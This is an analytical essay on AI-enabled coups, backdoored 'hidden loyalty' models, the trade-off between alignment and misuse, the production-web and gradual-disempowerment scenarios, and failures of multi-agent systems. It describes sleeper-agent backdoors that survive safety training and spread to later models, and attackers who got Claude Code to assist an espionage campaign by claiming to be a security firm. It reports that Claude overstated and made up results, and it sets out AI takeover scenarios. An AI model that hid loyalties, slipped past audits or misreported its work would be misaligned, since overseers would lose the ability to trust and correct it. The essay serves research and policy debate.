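The new ruler would also be hard to remove. Strikes are much less effective when AI can do the strikers' work, and a ruler who no longer needs supporters doesn't have to keep them happy.

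All this assumes that AI has taken over a large share of the relevant jobs. A president with a few thousand loyal drones and a human army still has to worry about the army. But some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the other units stayed in their barracks, so the danger could arrive well before full automation.

### Three routes to power

A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey him alone. He might insist that military systems put his orders above the law, and the government could rush those systems into service without proper safeguards for fear of falling behind a foreign rival. Loyal systems in civilian government could watch opponents, censor critics and produce propaganda until elections no longer threatened him.

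An AI company's leaders could give a model hidden loyalties, training it to appear law-abiding while it secretly served them. Bootstrapping makes this worse, because one compromised generation could pass its loyalty on to all its successors. An army might test some of those successors, find nothing wrong, and let them control weapons. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that behave well until a particular signal appears, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Those models were laboratory demonstrations, far less capable than anything that could stage a coup.

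The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few executives or officials might reserve these systems for themselves, perhaps citing security, and run millions of copies. If AI had also automated AI research, their project could get far ahead of everyone else's. They could then design new weapons without human engineers who might object, hack and take over military systems, or look for weak points in a constitution.

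The routes reinforce each other. An executive who has replaced his staff with loyal AI systems can tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, with no human employee there to notice.

### How much alignment a coup needs

The loyal workforce requires the most alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes static from dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned if its goals match its principal's now, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching as the principal's goals change. A ruler whose plans change often needs dynamic alignment, because an army that still pursues his old goals is useless to him and possibly dangerous.

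A hidden loyalty may need only a fixed instruction to hand over power when some condition is met. It is also an odd case for the definition of alignment, because the model does what the conspirator wants but is misaligned from the point of view of the company or army that uses it. Ordinary alignment research helps, because tools that look for a model's own hidden goals could also find goals that a person put there. But the conspirators may run the search themselves. For example, a company's chief executive could commission the audit, choose the auditors and retrain the model after they leave.

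Someone with exclusive access to an AI system may be able to misuse it even if it is only partly aligned. A model that can't be trusted to run a government might still find security flaws, and its owner could check whether each one was real. But in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that somebody attempting a coup would have to trust the AI with power and would have few people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. By the same reasoning, if the AI did hand power back to the person who gave the order, that would be good evidence that alignment had worked.

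An AI-enabled coup probably won't succeed for its human leader unless the AI is well aligned, but a leader who merely believes it is could still make a disastrous attempt.

### Lowering one risk and raising another

Companies that build AGI may therefore face a dilemma, because the system may take over if they fail to align it, and somebody may use it to take over if they succeed. The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks the second danger follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want.

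Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that both dangers are serious but reject the argument from definition. A company could in principle align a system with everyone whose interests count morally, leaving nobody outside the group for the system to harm. This answers Friederich in theory but helps little in practice, because it brings back the problem of combining conflicting wishes.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more worried by the techniques companies use. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, and therefore a better source of dangerous knowledge. Companies also train models to be harmless, which reduces this risk, but a small amount of further training can undo the harmlessness training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledged that its method could also make harmful systems easier to train. Representation engineering, which changes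 a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal activity, can make the model more honest or more deceptive.

Who can exploit a technique depends on access to the model. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it. Customers with permission to train it further can change its behavior. Altering its internal activity requires the weights, which people usually have only if they developed the model, stole the weights or downloaded them after the developer published them. The people who built a model therefore usually have the most power to misuse it.

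Without alignment training, a language model is hard to use for anything demanding, including crime. This is the main reason to think that alignment can raise the risk of misuse. Alignment research can still do more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 5%. Ignoring any overlap, the total risk falls from 12% to 9%, so the research is still worth doing. But a company that counted only the takeover risk would claim a gain of six percentage points instead of three.

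Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to attempt a takeover but too unreliable to carry out a long criminal plan. Or it might pose both dangers, helping a user commit one catastrophic crime while remaining likely to attempt a takeover later.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest research that might avoid the trade-off. Work on robustness could make a model harder to trick without giving anyone finer control over its goals. AI control aims to limit the harm a system can do even if misaligned. They also want papers on alignment techniques to include a short assessment of each technique's potential for misuse, and safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers as well as its users. They admit that their survey covers only a few techniques and that their conclusion is speculative. Their claim is narrower than the researcher Andrew Critch's argument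 that no technical advance is safe in itself.

They are more confident about governance. Slower races, outside risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm should each reduce misuse or takeover without making the other more likely. Publishing a model's weights is an exception because it helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely but also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

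### Developers or users

The AI researcher David Krueger raises a similar problem by asking whom the system should obey. In a December 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he invited his audience to imagine that everybody woke up a thousand times smarter. Many people would start exploiting flaws in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. This is roughly what happens if companies align powerful AI with its users. He then imagined that only OpenAI's Sam Altman woke up a million times smarter, which is roughly what happens if companies align it with its developers.

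Krueger thinks that aligning AI with its developers leads to "extreme concentration of power", and that aligning it with its users may lead to something like "anarchy". He concedes that people might adapt their norms in time if the change is smooth enough.

The harm users could do depends on whether the same tools help defenders as much as attackers. Thousands of newly capable programmers could repair software as fast as others broke into it. With a biological weapon, one attacker may be enough, and defenders can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way they fix software's. The harm the developer could do depends on whether courts, rivals and employees can still restrain the company.

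Today's companies combine the two by building models that serve users within limits the developer sets. This is probably better than either extreme, but it leaves some of both dangers, because users can get around the limits and the developer can change them.

### Misuse by outsiders

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that users had got past its safeguards. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", and that AI did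 80 to 90% of the work.

The attackers used a model that had safeguards. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, they deceived Claude into believing that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Claude was trying to help the principal it thought it had. A system that would refuse work it recognized as harmful can still do that work, because the same task may be legitimate for one customer and criminal for another.

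Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check them. This supports the idea of a trade-off, since a more reliable Claude would have been more useful to both the attackers and legitimate security testers.

The account comes mostly from Anthropic, whose product was involved, and outsiders can't check the attribution or the percentage. Anthropic had reasons to publicise the case, because it showed off the company's investigators and its model's abilities. Still, a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards. The case was also not isolated. The malware catalogue Malpedia attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's later September 2026 report on misuse, though a longer list may partly reflect better detection.

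In 2026 Anthropic also limited access to its strongest cyber capabilities. It did not generally release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, but offered it to selected organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic later announced it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

Anthropic has a team that investigates misuse by customers and can close accounts. Nobody inside a company has comparable power over its chief executive or over a government that wants the limits removed.

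### A government that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic had such a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), the company's chief executive said that the department already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but he refused to allow two further uses.

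One was mass surveillance of people inside the United States, which he called incompatible with democratic values. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He objected to these weapons mostly because current AI isn't reliable enough. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and had offered to help the department make them more reliable.

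According to Amodei, the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". It threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to force the removal of the safeguards. He said the last two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

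The department sent the designation on 4 March. Amodei confirmed this the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and said Anthropic would challenge the designation in court. He also wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost while the department moved to another provider.

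The courts have since split over two related designations. In the summer of 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a designation made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised national-security work. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law treated a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk. Anthropic said it was considering further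 review.

Each side had a worry that appears in the coup report, though neither was planning a coup. Anthropic didn't want to give a government unrestricted use of AI for surveillance and weapons, the tools a leader with a loyal AI workforce would rely on. The Pentagon didn't want its systems to depend on a model that might put its maker's wishes first. The Pentagon's worry resembles the fear of hidden loyalties, although Anthropic had announced its restrictions. An army has good reason to object if a private company can disable its equipment, as citizens do if the army can remove every restriction.

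The dispute also shows that one company's refusal can prevent little. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but it couldn't stop the department from buying another model. Amodei himself called the choice of contractors the department's prerogative.

### Who sets the limit and who can remove it

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for both developers and governments. They want developers to:

- write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications and government contracts, and have several independent groups test whether models follow them
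- search models, training data and code for hidden loyalties
- protect their systems against their own senior executives as well as outsiders
- share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities

They want governments to make these measures compulsory and to build enough technical expertise, in the legislature as well as the executive, to oversee them. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging frontier development into one national project unless other dangers make that necessary.

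Several of these measures rely on the model refusing. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, prohibits Claude from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The rule is sensible, and it counters the claim that an aligned model must do whatever it is told. But Anthropic, or anyone who steals the weights, can remove the rule and retrain the model.

A refusal that nobody could remove would protect the public from the developer's own leaders, but it would also prevent the developer from correcting a model that had learned to refuse the wrong things. Many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or redirect them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a corrigible system will also accept redirection towards a catastrophe. They expect an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse to mostly succeed, but people would have to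 be very sure of its judgement before giving it that power.

Refusals are useful even if retraining can remove them, because retraining takes time and usually requires several employees, who might question a chief executive's request for a model that will help with a coup. This protection weakens as AI takes over the employees' work, so Davidson and colleagues also want the AI systems that do research to refuse to insert hidden loyalties.

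Law-following AI is meant to let legislatures and courts decide which orders an AI must refuse, since they have a better claim to do so than a company. Such a system serves its principal only within the law, much as a soldier must refuse a plainly illegal order. If all military AI systems did this, a president could not use them to arrest the legislature.

The Pentagon dispute exposes a weakness in law-following AI. The department asked for "any lawful use", so a model limited only by the law would have complied. Amodei argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law before giving the order. Law-following AI would therefore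 work best against a sudden, blatant coup and worst against a slow one that is legal at each step. It would also need a way to determine whose reading of the law to follow when officials and courts disagree. Unless someone outside the company checks, whoever trains it can train it to stop obeying the law.

Restricted access doesn't depend on the model's judgement, since a criminal who can't reach the strongest model can't deceive it. But the company chooses who gets access, and its own staff already have it. If only a handful of people can use a very powerful system, the restriction creates the exclusive access that the coup report warns about. Project Glasswing reduces this danger somewhat by giving access to many organisations, though Anthropic selects them and can presumably remove them. Davidson and colleagues would want some of the parties with access to be able to hold the developer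 in check, and access for repairing software doesn't give them that ability.

They accept that a powerful leader could dismantle many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. They put more trust in arrangements that no single person can cancel, such as legislative oversight. They also think that leaders may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises. Rivals, they argue, have reason to agree on restrictions now, while none of them knows who would get the opportunity.

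That last argument is plausible for companies and political parties that are roughly equal in power. It is weaker for a government that already holds power and expects to keep it. Such a government is also the customer most able to make a developer remove its limits on the model. A single lab can decide what its model refuses, secure the weights and invite auditors, but the checks on its leaders and on the government it sells to have to come from institutions that neither the lab nor the government controls.

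## The production web scenario: many aligned systems and a result nobody wants

A coup needs somebody who wants power. But AI systems could also do great harm while working for ordinary owners, even if nobody intends it and every system does what its owner asked. To separate such cases from the rest, Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), classified the ways people delegate work to AI by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, with the humans first:

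- Single/single: a lawyer asks one assistant to draft a contract.
- Single/multi: a company runs a fleet of coding agents.
- Multi/single: millions of people with different views share one chatbot.
- Multi/multi: rival banks each use their own trading software.

An organisation counts as a single human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger leave open how united that is. OpenAI would have been hard to classify in the week its board fired Sam Altman.

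They claimed that technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had focused mainly on single/single delegation. That focus is understandable, since an AI system that killed everybody would clearly not have done what people wanted, and getting a system to do what even one person wants is still difficult. Single-lab alignment plans mostly fit this category too, with the company as the single human.

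Critch and Krueger expected single/single delegation not to last, a prediction they call the multiplicity thesis. Once a company can reliably delegate to one powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, and the company's founders may disagree about how to use it. The company can also make money by selling copies, and its competitors will try to build their own.

Critch and Krueger were less sure that people need to prepare for this scenario with technical research. Countries used ordinary diplomacy to agree in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading programs interacted in a way that none of the firms had planned, and share prices plunged within minutes. Critch and Krueger didn't predict which precedent AI would follow, but thought it wise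 to prepare for the worse one. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch went further and named externalities, costs that fall on people outside a deal, as the most likely way for AI to cause human extinction.

### How the production web forms

Critch described how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post from March 2021. His main scenario, the production web, has roughly six stages:

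1. Technology companies sell competing "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly.
2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates management. Some firms replace their chief executives.
3. The most automated firms do business faster than the rest, and increasingly with one another. Between them they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they can keep going without any outside supplier.
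4. One firm develops an assistant for engineers, which can also improve the management assistant. Within a few years most of these firms have no human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. People get a flood of cheap goods. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. Lawyers can't show that anybody has been harmed, because competition law looks mostly at whether consumers are getting a good deal.
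6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and less of what they make goes to humans. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until people can't survive.

The early stages are easy to believe, since they involve managers buying useful software. The move from the fifth stage to the sixth needs more explanation, because these companies still have owners, who also need breathable air. In the milder outcome that Jan Leike described to 80,000 Hours, companies neglect clean air but their shareholders still profit.

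### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch tells the story several ways, all with the same ending. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the new firms, and the others have to follow or lose business.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Talking the whole group out of going may be easier than keeping just one friend away from the restaurant.

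In the production web, competition keeps the process going. A firm that slows down loses business to one that doesn't, so removing or reforming a single firm only changes which firm does the next step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, says factors like monopoly, regulation and trade unions explain this more than particular firms' choices do. Critch also gives races between AI developers as an example.

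Not every such process is harmful. Critch mentions organisations that run dangerous operations safely for decades through routines that survive changes of staff. He also thinks it is worth both reducing competitive pressure and giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction. The scenario challenges the idea that companies can secure a good outcome by each aligning its own systems, but it is not an argument against alignment.

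### Two obedient systems

A small game shows how perfect obedience can produce a result that no owner wants. Two imaginary companies, Birch and Cedar, each have an AI system that decides whether to expand automated production as fast as possible or hold back. If both hold back, each owner gets 3. If both expand, they use up shared resources and each gets 1. If only one expands, its owner gets 4 and the other gets 0. Birch's payoff comes first in each cell:

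| | Cedar holds back | Cedar expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Birch expands** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Birch's owner tells its system to get the best result for Birch. If Cedar holds back, expanding earns Birch 4 instead of 3. If Cedar expands, expanding earns Birch 1 instead of 0. The system therefore expands regardless of what it expects Cedar to do. Cedar's system reasons the same way, so each owner ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 if both systems had held back.

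This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Neither system has disobeyed or deceived anyone, so more work on obedience wouldn't help. If Birch's system had held back on its own initiative, its owner would have got nothing and could reasonably have called it misaligned.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment underlies this debate, replied to Critch in the comments on the post. He asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't tell its board what was going wrong. If every firm is heading for an outcome its owners would hate, an aligned system should seek human help in avoiding it. He thought the important question was what agreements and treaties people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange.

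In the game, a warning alone is not enough. Even if Birch's owner knows that both companies are heading for a payoff of 1, expanding is still the better choice whatever Cedar does. A promise doesn't help much either, since whoever breaks it gets 4 instead of 3.

But suppose the systems help their owners draw up a contract under which any company that expands pays a penalty of 2 to a public fund:

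| | Cedar holds back | Cedar expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Birch expands** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Birch now does better by holding back whatever Cedar does. It earns 3 rather than 2 if Cedar also holds back, and 0 rather than −1 if Cedar doesn't. This is also true for Cedar, so the same two obedient systems now earn their owners 3 each. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect.

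The contract must be enforceable, which requires someone to notice when a company breaks it. If inspectors catch only some violations, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be more than 1. A penalty of 2 works only if they catch more than half of violations, and a penalty of 5 only if they catch more than a fifth. A third company that never signed can also expand while Birch and Cedar hold back. Critch pointed out that antitrust law may prevent such a bargain, since an agreement between competitors to produce less is normally a cartel.

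Companies that deal with each other repeatedly may not need a court. Suppose each company holds back until the other expands, and after that both expand for good. A company that expands first gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above one third, the expected loss is greater than the gain, so each company does better by holding back. This works only if each company can see what the other did. It also fails if a company can win so decisively in one round that its rival cannot retaliate.

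Aligned systems could help with much of this by drafting terms, spotting violations and giving owners honest forecasts. Christiano's reply is therefore strong wherever an agreement can be enforced, but someone still has to enforce it.

### Where they still disagree

Critch and Christiano agree that better cooperation would make the world safer and that more progress on alignment would help. Christiano also accepts that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

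Critch and Christiano disagree about whether the systems in the production web are aligned, and Christiano thinks they clearly aren't. Critch describes the firms' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" tuned to yield productive business practices. A firm that builds factories while its shareholders run out of food is failing its shareholders, and Christiano considers this the main mystery of the story. Investing heavily to keep up with competitors doesn't explain it, because an aligned firm could do the same and still hand over the proceeds when its owners asked.

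Critch answered by describing how the drift might start. At first the automated chief executive checks in with the board regularly. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to hold fewer of them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but no one manages to arrange a deal. The company ends up far from what anybody wanted, even though each step followed an instruction.

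Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned", noting that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is far from 1.

This is partly a dispute about a word, but another commenter suggested turning it into a factual question about how much work it would take to keep the system on track. If a small team could do it in a few days, and the board skipped this to save time, the system was only slightly misaligned and competition caused most of the damage. If it would take a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the failure was technical from the start.

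They also disagree about how much it costs a competitor to look after people. Christiano thinks it costs very little. He imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the second owner's wealth would grow about 6,900-fold, so their share would fall by less than a third. Either way, a society rich enough to have a production web could easily afford to feed its people.

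Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but worried about the early stages. He argued that systems whose only aim is to acquire resources might strike deals with one another more easily than the humans they serve can, because they share that simple aim. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He argued that if American and Chinese widget makers cooperated against their own countries, a US firm would have to share its know-how with Chinese firms for nothing, and would then lose to firms that charged for theirs. Critch replied that automated companies negotiate faster and could give each other better prices whenever both gained. Christiano's argument seems stronger, because what Critch describes is ordinary trade and doesn't explain why the companies would abandon their owners.

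Critch and Christiano largely kept their positions on what new researchers should do. Critch thought companies already had strong incentives to make AI systems do what the companies want, so an extra researcher would achieve more by working on bargaining and cooperation between the systems' owners. He wasn't asking existing alignment researchers to stop. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment in 2021 and that early work could have a large effect. He also doubted that commercial pressure would be enough, since many customers would be fairly satisfied with a system that only appears to do a good job.

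Another commenter thought that governments would step in, because a handful of governments and companies are powerful enough to force a slowdown, and honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that conflict or unregulated AI is likely to kill them along with everyone else. Critch wasn't convinced, and gave his personal guesses. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would progressively give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI power. He said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years.

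The production web as written seems to need a serious failure of single/single alignment, so Christiano is right about the extinction story. But *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each is aligned, and that developers can't safely leave the problem to the systems themselves. One reason is that a negotiator can gain by committing first. If Birch's system makes an irreversible threat to fight unless it gets 80% of a disputed resource, Cedar's best response is to accept 20%. If both systems make that threat before learning of the other's, they fight. Neither has to be misaligned for this to happen, although an owner would be foolish to give a system that much authority without asking how often such threats go wrong.

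Critch's post includes a military version of the danger. Two countries use AI to detect attacks, and each promises overwhelming retaliation. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the retaliation doesn't help if they have orders to act on the system's reports. This case depends much less than the production web does on the AI systems having bad aims. No court could enforce an agreement between the two sides.

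### Losing influence without a crisis

Jan Kulveit, Krueger and their co-authors developed a slower version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that incremental progress in AI could remove people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a sudden leap in technology or an openly hostile AI system. As in the argument about coups, the danger is that institutions stop depending on people, but here it can arise without anyone plotting to seize power.

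Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. As wages become a smaller share of income, people have less power to decide, through earning and spending, what the economy produces.

In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read, watch and believe. Kulveit rejects the idea that people with money will stay in control of culture. He says economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely forms those preferences. He points to anonymous Twitter accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing American politics, although the people behind them have almost no economic power.

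The state currently gets most of its taxes from its citizens' work. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Politicians may still pass the laws, but AI systems might advise them on which laws to pass, draft them and interpret them.

Losses in one area could cause losses in the others. In *Position*, a shorter version for a machine-learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how economic power shapes political decisions and the stories people tell, while cultural change affects the economy and politics. They think the result could be irreversible. They say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

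Much of the outcome depends on whom the systems serve. Kulveit expects AI systems in institutions to follow the institution's interests more than those of the people nominally in charge. He compared this to Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, which has its origins in thirteenth-century customs collection. Kings once had a lot of say over those taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to them.

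One critic objected that people did notice English kings losing their power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and Parliament drove James II from the throne. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders elsewhere. This weakens the analogy, but people can also lose influence without any obvious moment to fight back.

### What the critics say is missing

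The most detailed published criticism is by Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding all the power. He guesses that such gradual outcomes are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

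Davidson argues that people who lose their wages can still own capital and have AI systems invest it for them, so they would lose out to the machines only if their AI advisers were badly misaligned. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, however good their advice. Another commenter answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they favour rich, well-connected humans over everyone else, including machines. That is a real danger, but as Davidson said, it is a problem of concentration of power.

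The co-author had a better point about theft. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing. If everyone lived on investments or state payments, one change in the law could ruin them, and they couldn't threaten to strike.

Davidson also questions whether it is bad to hand decisions to AI. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that an aligned system might give people more effective control over what happens to them, and that not handing over decisions could be a grave mistake. He adds that society may be able to respond to gradual problems as they emerge, whereas by the time a takeover or coup is apparent it may be too late. But the extra time helps only if the people who notice a problem can still act on it, and Kulveit and his co-authors fear that people will lose that ability.

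Another criticism is that honest AI advisers would warn people if they predicted that some way of running a government would leave humans powerless, and people would then choose another. This is essentially Christiano's reply to Critch applied to a whole society. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author answered that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems in people's favour. He wasn't certain, and said his view depended mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might race to make binding threats. The weaker states might refuse any complicated deal for fear that a cleverer diplomat had hidden a trap in it.

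Kulveit's side also has to explain why people who see their influence shrinking would let it continue. Another of his co-authors suggested that some would knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and leave an AI system free to use the estate in any way afterwards. Once a few people had done this, others would have to do the same to keep up. This is possible, but only if a great many people care very little about what comes after them.

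*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while humans lose power. This assumption seems weak, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, sabotage or a new government long before people became powerless, and any of these might halt the progress that the scenario depends on. A war or a financial crash could also halt it, or lead governments to automate faster.

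### What is known about groups of AI agents

The scenarios are about whole economies, so no experiment can test them directly. Researchers can study what happens when AI agents work together, but the evidence so far is mostly about much smaller groups.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they want the same thing but get in each other's way, and they come into conflict when their aims differ, as Birch's and Cedar's do. In collusion they cooperate when somebody else needs them to compete. The report also lists seven conditions that make trouble more likely:

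- information that some agents have and others lack
- network effects, where connections between agents spread errors
- selection pressures, which favour some kinds of agent over others
- destabilising dynamics, such as the feedback in the flash crash
- difficulty in making commitments and trusting them
- emergent agency, where a group behaves like an agent in its own right
- security weaknesses that appear only when agents interact

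The production web combines several of these, above all selection pressure.

One of the report's collusion cases is the German retail petrol market, where stations use software to set prices. The repeated version of the Birch and Cedar game shows how stations can collude without a contract. If holding back means keeping the price high, each station's software only has to learn that cutting the price leads to a price war. The owners then get 3 each, and drivers pay more for petrol. So the kind of cooperation that would protect people in the production web can also harm them, depending on who is outside the agreement. A company that tested its pricing system in isolation would miss this problem, because the system would appear to work as intended.

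The largest body of evidence on teams of language-model agents comes from Mert Cemri and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, who studied records of agents working together and classified what went wrong. According to Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, the study covers 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks and identifies 14 kinds of failure. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a news summary of the work, groups them into failures of specification (poor instructions), failures of coordination, and failures to check the result properly.

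These teams worked on shared tasks for one user, which makes them single/multi in Critch and Krueger's terms. Their results show that capable agents don't necessarily work well as a team, which is weak evidence against the hope that AI systems will solve coordination problems for their owners. But the researchers built more robust teams once they knew what was failing. This work doesn't test what agents do when their owners' interests conflict.

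Adding more agents to check the work may help less than it seems to. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that similar agents can all fail at once, and that the failure looks like agreement. Suppose three agents review a piece of code, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three will miss it one time in ten. In both cases, the person in charge will see three confident approvals.

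A developer can run tests like these on its own agents and check them for collusion, the subject of *Colosseum* (2026). Testing how its agents behave with a competitor's is harder, because the developer needs access to the competitor's systems and records. In the German petrol market, someone looking only at one station's software would see a program raising its owner's profits. An investigator needs prices from competing stations to find the collusion.

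## Automated alignment researchers and who directs their work

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team before the team could build an automated alignment researcher, but by August 2026 researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley had built something that deserves the name for one kind of problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe AI agents that train bad behaviour out of other models. The agents worked on ten failures:

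- sycophancy: giving up a true answer because the user believes something else
- jailbreaks: complying with a harmful request wrapped in a trick
- prompt injection: obeying an instruction hidden in the material the model is processing
- power seeking: taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need
- deception: saying something under pressure that conflicts with what the model knows
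- hallucination: making claims that the source it was given doesn't support
- social bias: letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes
- privacy violation: revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't
- reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty: answering confidently when it doesn't know

### How the agents worked

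For each failure, four "librarian" agents surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, picked a method and described it in a short paper before testing it. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored it. The result went onto a shared forum and leaderboard so the other agents could build on it.

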